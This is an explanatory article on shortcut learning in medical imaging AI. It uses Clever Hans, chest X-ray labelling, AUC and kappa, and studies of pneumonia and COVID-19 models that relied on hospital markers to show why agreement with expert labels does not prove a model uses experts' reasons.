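# Models that match expert labels through shortcuts: what agreement with experts shows

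## Expert labels, agreement scores and the horse called Clever Hans

In 1904, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, read German and recognise musical notes. Experiments that autumn showed that he was watching his questioners and stopping his count when they moved. Machine-learning researchers have since borrowed his name, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses "Clever Hans predictor" for a model that bases its decisions on spurious correlations, meaning links in its training data that need not hold elsewhere. A model that learned from radiologists' readings of chest X-rays may agree with radiologists on nearly every image, but that agreement alone doesn't show whether the model responds to signs of disease or to a scanner's marker, the hospital of origin, or a tube in the patient's chest.

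### What Pfungst did with the horse

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, who showed him for free in a courtyard around noon each day. Hans tapped out his answers with his right forefoot. When a visitor asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped 9 and then 10, and for the factors of 28 he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, among them the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager, examined the case and declared that they had found no tricks. This was plausible because Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away, and one member of the group, Count zu Castell, had got forty correct answers from him in eight days. Even the sceptics accepted that Hans gave right answers, but people disagreed about where the answers came from. Some credited him with reasoning, some with an enormous memory, and others suspected secret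 signals.

*Clever Hans* (Pfungst 1911, first published in German in 1907) describes the tests that settled the matter, which Oskar Pfungst carried out with Stumpf in October and November 1904. Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see, and Hans tapped correctly in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests. In one run Hans tapped 14 for a card marked 8, then tapped 8 once von Osten knew the card. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the failures.

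Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans kept straining to look round the edge, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not tell whether he had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those doubtful tests right. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight. By that count, Hans would have been right about half the time without seeing the questioner, which would have suggested that he needed no visual signal.

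Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After setting a problem, a questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped, by Pfungst's estimate about 0.3 seconds later. Hans was getting the answers from his questioners, who had no idea they were giving them. He could still answer when a man turned his back on him, so he didn't need to read faces, although retellings often say he did. Pfungst then produced wrong answers on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

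### How an X-ray gets its expert label

Take a model that looks for pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung. Its developers collect chest X-rays and attach an expert label to each: 1 if a radiologist found pneumothorax, 0 if not. The model, a network with millions of adjustable numbers, turns the pixels of an image into a score *p* between 0 and 1. A formula then measures how far the score lies from the label *y*. The usual one is

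loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

For a positive image, a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training program adjusts each of the model's numbers slightly to lower the average loss, takes the next batch of images, and repeats this thousands of times. The radiologist may have seen a fine line at the edge of the lung with no blood vessels beyond it, but the formula includes only the label, 1. A survey from Darmstadt, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), illustrates this with photographs of land birds and water birds, where the training data contain images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a water bird.

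In the largest collections, the labels come from text. *CheXpert* (2019) introduced 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, with the reports that radiologists had written about them between 2002 and 2017. A program with hand-written rules searched each report for 14 observations and marked them positive, negative or uncertain. For instance, it turned the phrase "unremarkable cardiomediastinal silhouette" into a 0, or negative, for an enlarged outline of the heart and its surroundings. This method takes little work and scales to any archive, but the program can misread a sentence, and a radiologist writing for the treating doctor may leave out what that doctor already knows. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that two radiologists checked 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, a similar collection,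 and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. Some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the images, since it was greatest for subtle findings.

In a direct reading, a radiologist looks at the image and records what is there, without using a report. Labels from reports and from direct readings can differ for the same patient because the experts had different evidence. For the comparison in *VisualCheXbert* (2021), the radiologists who labelled the images saw no report or patient history, and the one who labelled the reports saw no image. Pneumonia, for example, is a clinical diagnosis that doctors reach partly from fever, cough and blood tests, and the CheXpert team kept it as a label only to stand for images that suggested infection. If whoever wrote a report knew the patient had a fever, the label may partly reflect the fever, and a model can match that part of the label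 only through features of the image that happen to occur with fever.

The third and most expensive method is a panel's consensus. Five radiologists independently labelled the 500 cases of the CheXpert test set, and a majority vote can turn their five answers into one. The vote protects the label from one radiologist's mistake, but it also hides how often experts disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that all five gave the same answer about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in only 232 of the 500 cases. Newer datasets mix the methods. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), a language model proposed a list of findings for each X-ray, and radiologists chose between "agree all", "agree mostly" and "disagree". This saves labour but may bias the radiologists towards the model's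 list, in which case a later model's agreement with them would partly be agreement with another model.

### AUC and Cohen's kappa

Researchers then test the finished model on cases it has not seen and report how well it agrees with the labels. Two measures are common.

For a model that gives each case a score, the AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a test set holds two positive X-rays, which the model scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative ones, which it scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive image scores higher in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it at 0.83, and a hospital cannot use it to decide where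 to set the cut-off for raising an alarm.

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts and corrects for luck. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own rate of positives but assigned them at random. If a radiologist and a model each call 10 of 100 X-rays positive, and 5 of these are the same X-rays, they agree on 5 positives and 85 negatives, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90. A model that called every image negative would also agree with this radiologist 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

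In the RSNA benchmark, the kappa between one radiologist and the panel's majority ranged from 0.484 for airspace opacity, a hazy patch in the lung, to 0.809 for hiatal hernia. If the labels include an "uncertain" category, researchers must also decide how to score it. They can count a disagreement between positive and negative more heavily than one between positive and uncertain, or count every "uncertain" as a match or as a miss. This choice can change kappa a lot, so a score means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

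### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and confounders

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by putting a drain, a thin tube, through the chest wall to let the air out, so many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax also show a drain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drain appears in 80% of the positive X-rays and 10% of the negative ones, and that a model only detects drains. In a random pair of one positive and one negative X-ray, only the positive one shows a drain with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two tie with probability 0.26, and ties count half, so the model's AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, even though it uses no information about the lung.

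The link between drains and the label is a *spurious correlation*, which exists in the data but need not hold elsewhere. The Darmstadt survey calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to an input feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. A feature with a spurious link to the label is a *shortcut* only if a model relies on it. Whether a feature is relevant depends on the label. CheXpert's 14 observations include "support devices", the tubes, wires and implants that show up on an X-ray, and a model that learns to find those should look at drains.

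A *confounder* is a factor related to both what the image looks like and how often the label is positive. The standard example is hospital of origin, which was central to a well-known study of pneumonia across three hospital systems. If one hospital treats sicker patients and also stamps its X-rays with its own marker, the marker predicts pneumonia although neither causes the other. Many machine-learning papers loosely call the marker itself the confounder, which the survey advises against. It is clearer to call the hospital the confounder, the marker's link to pneumonia the spurious correlation, and the marker a shortcut only once a model depends on it.

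Reports of shortcuts often fail to distinguish three facts that need separate evidence. The first is that a feature correlates with the label, which anyone can establish by counting in the data before a model exists. The second is that the feature can be read from the model's internals. To test this, researchers freeze the model, record its intermediate numbers for many images, and train a small second classifier to predict the feature (say, the patient's age or the hospital) from those numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the numbers contain that information. The third is that the model relies on the feature, which does not follow from the second. If a model's last step computes 2*a* + 0*b*, where *b* records whether a drain is present, a second classifier could read the drain from *b* without error, yet changing *b* would never change the output. To show reliance, researchers have to change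 the feature, or the model's internal record of it, and see what happens to the answer. The survey describes one such method, ShorT, which alters how strongly a medical model encodes an attribute such as age or race and measures the effect on its performance and fairness.

In the courtyard, Pfungst also had to distinguish the cues Hans used from those that were merely available. One critic was certain that Hans took his cue from the questioner's hand as it went into a pocket full of carrots. This was a sensible guess, since the hand was in plain view and a reward followed each right answer. Pfungst tested hand movements, including that one, and Hans did not respond to them.

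### Three claims behind one score

A team that reports an AUC of 0.95 may want readers to accept any of three claims. The most modest, *agreement here*, is that the model matches the expert labels on new cases from the hospitals that supplied its training data. *Agreement elsewhere* is the claim that it will also match expert labels at other hospitals, on other scanners and in later years. *Shared reasons* is the claim that the model matches the labels because it relies on the features of a case that experts treat as evidence for their answer.

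An internal test, which uses held-back cases from the training hospitals, measures agreement with the labels at those hospitals. If a program extracted the labels from written reports, a high score shows that the model matches the program's output. Measuring agreement elsewhere requires an external test at hospitals that had no part in the training. The drain detector scores 0.85 at its original hospital, but it would fall to 0.5 at a hospital where every X-ray was taken before treatment. At a hospital that inserts drains as often and as early as the first one, it would still score 0.85 and pass the external test.

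Hans passed a test of that sort. The explorer Carl Schillings came to the courtyard a sceptic and was convinced when Hans answered him too. But a new questioner who knew the answer made the same jerk of the head, so changing the questioner did not remove the cue. A questioner who did not know the answer exposed it. A model can therefore agree with experts in a new setting without sharing their reasons. Conversely, a model that does use the experts' sign, the fine line at the edge of the lung, may fail at a clinic whose older scanner blurs that line.

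Published work mostly supports the modest claim. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models (large models trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks) to medical images. They could confirm an independent external test in 173 studies (24.5%). Some of the others may have run one that the reviewers could not verify, but readers of those papers have no confirmed evidence that the agreement would hold at another hospital.

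## Why matching the labels does not settle which features a model uses

The training loss depends on the expert's label but not on the expert's reasons, so models that use different features can have the same loss. Each training step also uses the label but not the reasons. To adjust a weight, one of the numbers the model learns, the training program multiplies the error, *p* − *y*, by how much the model's raw output (the number it converts into *p*) would change if that weight changed.

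Suppose that every pneumothorax image in a collection shows both the line and a drain, and that no other image shows either. One model scores an image 0.9 if it detects the line and 0.1 otherwise. Another model does the same with the drain. Each has a loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.105, on every image, so the two losses are equal on any batch. Both models also reach an AUC of 1 on an internal test, because the held-back images from the collection follow the same pattern.

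### Models that tie on the test

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, traced failures in image recognition, language processing and game-playing to shortcut learning. Their example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at top right or bottom left, moons appeared at top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels. All three would also pass a test on new pictures with the same layout. The network did well on such a test but did no better than chance when the positions no longer matched the training pictures, which showed that it had learned position. People would go by shape, but nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended rule.

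D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-back data of the same kind. One of their examples is a forecast made early in an epidemic, when only the growth rate can be estimated from case counts. In a simple standard model, the growth rate is β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a patient stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2. Both pairs fit the early counts, but each patient initially infects 3 others under the first pair and 1.4 under the second. In their simulation, models with identical fits to the early data predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

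Researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the last training stage. The copies had similar AUCs on 3,712 held-back photographs. On 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, their AUCs spread more widely than the smaller sample would easily explain (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition model also varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but the researchers called these results exploratory, and chance could explain most of the variation. Neither experiment identifies which features the copies used, but the retina result shows that models with similar scores on held-back photographs can perform differently with a new camera. A check on one trained copy therefore may not hold for a copy retrained with the same data and code.

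D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the shortcut carries information that the image otherwise lacks. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around a skin lesion that they suspect is cancerous, and their suspicion may rest on things the photograph doesn't show. A model can then reach the lowest possible loss only by using the ink, so every well-trained copy will use it. Retraining an underspecified model might produce one that uses the intended features, but retraining on the ink-marked photographs would not.

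### Why training favours easily learned features

When several models match the labels equally well, chance partly decides which one training produces, as it did with the retina copies, but training also favours features that are easy to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reported an extreme case in networks trained on data where several features each predicted the label perfectly. The AUC stayed at 1.00 when the researchers scrambled every feature except the simplest, but dropped to about 0.5 when they scrambled only that one.

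The lean can begin with the first training step. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a model with two inputs and labels coded as +1 or −1. One input is the true feature, which always equals the label times a strength β*c*. The other is a shortcut of strength β*s*, which matches the label in a share α of cases. If the weights start at zero, every score is 0.5, and the push on each weight is proportional to the average of input times label. That average is β*c* for the true feature and β*s*(2α − 1) for the shortcut, because the cases where the shortcut is wrong cancel some of those where it is right. The shortcut gets the larger push if

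β*s*(2α − 1) > β*c*

A shortcut that matches the label 95% of the time meets this condition once its signal is more than 1.11 times as strong as the true feature's, even though the true feature always matches the label. In the paper's experiments with a linear model, the learned behaviour changed at this boundary.

A network that learns a shortcut first sometimes comes to rely more on the true feature later in training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label. It learned the colour quickly, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. Their analysis also found that training on small batches favours the true feature, while using all the data at every step favours the shortcut, but they assumed that the network already contains a separate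 part for each feature.

The correction can also fail. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear model 1,000 training cases with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, matched the label in 90% of cases and was ten times as large, so by the condition above its first push was eight times as strong. The other 298 were noise. The model got every training case right, and its loss fell to about 10⁻⁹. On new cases where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, the model was right less than 40% of the time, worse than chance.

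Puli and colleagues attribute this to the usual loss, which steers a model that can fit all its training data towards the smallest weights that still get every case right by a fixed margin. Because the shortcut is ten times as large as the true feature, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the true feature. The model then fits the cases where the shortcut is wrong by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues designed loss functions that discourage overly large margins, and models trained with them relied less on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks.

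But controlling the margin may not be enough. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) showed in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that in linear networks the shortcut can keep its influence because cases of the same type differ from one another. In an invented example, pneumothorax with a drain makes up 45% of cases and pneumothorax without one 5%. If every type of case has a variance of 1 and the types are equally distinct, the paper's formula gives a weight of 0.31 to the common type and 0.05 to the rare one. With no variation within types, both weights would be 1.

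A feature's size in the image affects how easily a network learns it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the label. A standard image network relied too heavily on the circle when it was the larger shape, even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. By that measure, a drain across the chest is probably more available than a thin line at the edge of the lung. They also proved that a simplified two-layer network is biased towards available features when it uses a common kind of non-linear unit, but not when it is purely linear. Puli and colleagues' linear model did rely on a shortcut, but its data included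 a perfect feature and hundreds of noise inputs that it could use to memorise the exceptions.

More data can push in either direction. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the labels. A rule has a fixed cost in bits, which is larger for a complicated rule, and a further cost for every case that it predicts imperfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three rules:

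| Rule | Fixed cost (bits) | Extra cost per case (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.5 |
| Experts' sign | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Experts' sign plus the hospital's signature | 10,000 | 0 |

The theory predicts that a model will switch to the experts' sign at 2,250 cases (900/0.4) and to the rule that also recognises the hospital at 90,000 (9,000/0.1). A larger archive could therefore remove a crude shortcut and later introduce a subtle one, such as the hospital identity that a well-known pneumonia model learned to detect. In experiments with coloured, watermarked digits, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though, and the theory does not yet cover tasks with many partly predictive features, which would include most X-rays. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR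 Model* (2026) proves that, for a rule that depends on two inputs jointly, an amount of data that is enough to learn the rule on its own is not enough when the data also contain a simpler shortcut.

The same preference for easy features helps when the true feature is the easy one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports an experiment on images of digits with an added pixel that revealed the label. Ordinary training did better than Muon, a training algorithm that learns features more evenly, when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. *Position* (2026) adds that the preference may come partly from the data, since networks may learn common patterns first and those patterns may tend to be simple. The theory makes it more likely that a model relies on a strong, common and conspicuous shortcut, but it cannot establish that a particular model does.

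### A worked example with two features

When a shortcut adds information, a model that uses it has a lower loss than one that doesn't. For example, let *s* be the sign the experts use and *k* the shortcut. Within each class, the two are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The average of *s* is 1 higher in positive cases than in negative ones, and the average of *k* is 2 higher.

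The AUC of one feature is the chance that a random positive case has a higher value than a random negative case. The difference between the two values is normal, with mean *d*, the gap between the class averages, and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The AUC is therefore Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. This gives Φ(0.71) = 0.76 for the experts' sign and Φ(1.41) = 0.92 for the shortcut.

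When features are independent and have equal variance, the best score weights each feature by the gap between its class averages, which here gives *s* + 2*k*. The class averages of this score differ by 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, and its variance within a class is 1² + 2² = 5. The gap is therefore 5/√5 = 2.24 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of Φ(2.24/√2) = 0.94. A model trained on plenty of data would come close to this score, because no other score has a lower expected loss.

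At a hospital where the shortcut is unrelated to the label, the gap in *k* is 0, so the gap in the score shrinks to 1×1 + 2×0 = 1. The variance is still 5, because *k* still varies from patient to patient and the model still gives it a weight of 2. The AUC is Φ(1/√10) = 0.62. The link can also reverse, for instance at a hospital where pneumothorax patients have their X-rays before treatment and most of the drains belong to patients with fluid around the lung. If the gap in *k* becomes −2, the gap in the score is 1 − 4 = −3, and the AUC is Φ(−3/√10) = 0.17.

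| Link between shortcut and label | Experts' sign only | Shortcut only | Best combination from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Absent | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Reversed | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

A developer who chose among these models by internal score would discard the only one whose AUC holds up at the other hospitals. The combined model does worse than the experts' sign once the gap in *k* falls from 2 to below about 0.62, so the link doesn't have to vanish. Hermann and colleagues, using a similar pair of normally distributed features, measure shortcut bias as how much more a model relies on the shortcut than the best combination of the features does. A network with that bias would put even more weight on *k* than the combined model does, and its AUC would fall below 0.62 when the link disappeared.

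*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label beyond the true feature during training, but none once the model is in use. This definition fits the middle row of the table but leaves out the case that Puli and colleagues studied, where the model used a shortcut that added no information beyond a perfect feature.

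### How much a high score should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts a size on the support that agreement gives. Let R be the hypothesis that a model relies on the experts' reasons, and S the hypothesis that it relies on a shortcut. Then

odds of R against S after the test = odds before the test × P(score | R) / P(score | S)

where P(score | R) is the chance of a score this good if R is true. Agreement supports R only to the extent that a shortcut model would have been less likely to do as well on the same test.

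In this invented example, a hospital thinks a model is equally likely to use the experts' reasons (R) or to detect drains (S). On the internal test, 80% of models that use the experts' reasons would reach an AUC of 0.9, and so would 70% of drain detectors. The ratio is 1.14, so a pass raises the probability of R from 50% to 53%. On a test set of patients without drains, 60% of models that use the experts' reasons would reach 0.9, but only 5% of drain detectors would. The ratio is 12, so a pass raises the probability of R from 50% to 92%. A larger internal test set would hardly change the first ratio, because it would measure the AUC more precisely for both kinds of model.

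The theory of easy features affects the odds the hospital assigns before the test. If the shortcut is strong and conspicuous, the hospital might start out 20% confident, instead of 50%, that the model doesn't rely on it. A pass on the internal test would then raise that confidence to 22%, and a pass on the drain-free test would raise it to 75%.

A high score can count against R. In the two-feature example, no model that uses only the experts' sign can have a true AUC above 0.76, so an internal score of 0.92 is strong evidence that the model uses something else. With real images nobody knows the exact limit, but a score far above what radiologists achieve from the same images is a reason to look for a shortcut, though the model may have found a genuine sign that radiologists overlook.

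Developers can estimate P(score | S) by training a model on the suspected shortcut alone. Geirhos and colleagues recommend such baselines and cite one that answered questions about a film without the film. If drains alone give an AUC of 0.85, as in the earlier invented example, an AUC of 0.85 from the full model is weak evidence that it uses anything else.

Geirhos and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who advised in 1903 against crediting an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one could explain its behaviour. Under their rule, people should not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. Bayes' rule is milder. When R and S predict a score equally well, the odds don't change, so someone with good prior grounds for R can keep believing it. The choice between R and S leaves out models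 that use both, like the combined model in the table. For those models, it is more useful to ask how much of the agreement would remain without the shortcut, and that may be all that matters to a hospital that wants only reliable outputs.

### Data without a usable shortcut, and tests that break one

The argument no longer holds if the model has no shortcut to use. If developers balance the training data so that the gap in *k* is zero, the best weight on *k* is also zero, and a well-trained model in the two-feature example has only the experts' sign to rely on. A network's design can also prevent it from using a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a picture, could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons.

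But developers can balance only the features they think of. Networks can use fine patterns that are almost invisible to people, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that adding data rarely removes opportunities for shortcuts. Li and colleagues prove that if a task has a true feature and a model makes some mistakes on it, a shortcut feature must exist. But their definition of a shortcut feature is so broad that it includes the model's own pattern of answers, so a hospital cannot use the theorem to find out whether a drain or a scanner marker is involved.

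A test can also separate R from S by breaking the link between the shortcut and the label. D'Amour and colleagues call such evaluations stress tests. A team can report results separately for subgroups, such as pneumothorax patients with and without a drain. It can use data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as the photographs from the new camera. It can also change a detail that shouldn't affect the output and check whether the output changes. Passing is evidence that the model doesn't rely on the shortcut tested, but it may rely on others. If a network still told stars from moons after the researchers had shuffled their positions, it might be using shape, or it might be counting white pixels, since the moons would still be smaller. To rule out pixel counting, the researchers would also have to vary the sizes.

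## Testing models at hospitals they were not trained on

Testing a model at a new hospital can expose shortcuts because scanners, markers, patients and routines vary between hospitals. A drop in AUC is a warning that the model may have used a shortcut. But some drops have other causes, and some shortcuts work just as well at the new hospital.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The best-known test of this kind is by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. The expert labels came from radiologists' written reports. Curators read the Indiana reports, and programs extracted the labels from the others.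 They trained the same type of image network on data from NIH, Mount Sinai and both, and measured each version's AUC on images not used to train it.

| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

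The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled internal test and 0.815 at Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from a difference between the two training hospitals. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

Suppose a rule ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one, with the same score for all X-rays from the same hospital. Mount Sinai had 14,515 of the two hospitals' 15,868 positive X-rays, so 91.5% of the positives get the higher score. NIH had 110,767 of the 138,648 negatives, so 79.9% of the negatives get the lower score. The AUC is the probability that a random positive outranks a random negative, with ties counted as half. For any rule that gives only two scores, it equals the mean of these two rates, which here is 0.857. When Zech and colleagues ran such a rule on their test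 images, its AUC was 0.861.

Recognising the hospital, combined with a moderate ability to detect pneumonia, could explain the trained model's AUC of 0.931. By the same counts, about 73% of the positive-negative pairs combine a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative, 18% lie within Mount Sinai and 7% within NIH. Suppose the model ranked all the pairs in that 73% correctly because it recognised the hospital, matched its separate AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospitals, and got the remaining 2% wrong. Its pooled AUC would be 0.93. This calculation doesn't prove that the model worked that way.

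The model's score fell from 0.931 on the pooled internal test to 0.815 at Indiana because the pooled score had overstated how well the model could separate patients with and without pneumonia at any single hospital. Within one hospital, the hospital's identity is the same for every patient and cannot help to rank them. The model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so it did not lose its ability to detect pneumonia when it moved to Indiana. A doctor there who relied on the pooled score would still expect too much of the model. At the threshold that caught 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, it also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 X-rays without pneumonia.

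### Whether the pneumonia models used the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to test whether the images reveal which hospital they came from. It identified the source correctly for more than 99.9% of the test images from NIH and Mount Sinai and for 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the picture, but the network could identify the hospital without it. The network divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

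A model trained and used at only one hospital can have the same problem. Another network classified Mount Sinai's portable X-rays as coming from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), and the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were also stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards.

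These networks show that the images contain the information, but a pneumonia model might still not use it. The team therefore built five sets of training data that differed only in the link between hospital and pneumonia. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In the table, the column for hospital alone gives the result of the two-rate calculation above for each set.

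| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC of hospital alone | Model's internal AUC | Model's AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Models scored higher on the internal test when the hospital was a better predictor of the label, whichever hospital had the higher rate. With equal rates, the internal and Indiana scores were almost the same. This is good evidence that the models relied on the hospital when it was useful, as expected from the argument about the training loss. The decline at Indiana is less certain than the internal rise because Indiana had only 39 positive cases, which gives each score there a margin of error of about ±0.09.

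### COVID-19 models trained on separate collections

Both of Zech's training hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia, but early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicts the label perfectly. Joseph Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). He explained that common methods for weakening a spurious correlation fail here because the data contain no exceptions to learn from.

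In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays to see what they learned. Their Dataset I followed the usual recipe, combining 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH with a collection of 408 images, mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers, that supplied the positives. Dataset II was meant to be fairer because both parts came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones taken at several hospitals in a different period.

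The model trained on Dataset I had an AUC of 0.992 on held-back images and 0.76 on Dataset II. Guessing gives 0.5, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing on the second dataset. When it was trained on Dataset II instead, its AUC fell from 0.995 on held-back images to 0.70 on Dataset I. Simpler networks showed similar gaps. DeGrave and colleagues published these results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

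Most of the positive labels in this study were laboratory results, not expert readings. All 1,596 positives from Valencia came from a PCR test for the virus or a blood test for antibodies. The negative labels needed no expert judgment about COVID-19 either, because the NIH X-rays date from 1992 to 2015, before the disease existed. So although the study shows how a model can match a label without using signs of disease, most of its scores do not measure agreement with radiologists.

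The publication figures in Dataset I probably showed visible disease, while a patient in Valencia could test positive and have a normal X-ray. A model that had learned real signs of disease might therefore fail because "positive" meant something different in each dataset. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Valencia images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted possible or definite signs of COVID-19. Their supplement reports that the AUC still fell, from 0.973 internally to 0.74 on Dataset I. The difference in labels therefore did not explain the gap, and the model failed even with labels based on radiologists' findings. But all the positives still came from a different collection than the negatives, so relabelling did not remove the confounding.

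Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the output, often highlighted the letters or tokens that show the left or right side of the body. These markers looked different in the two halves of each dataset. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 (the model's raw output) rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the probability from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still gave a probability of about 99%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few changed the output as much.

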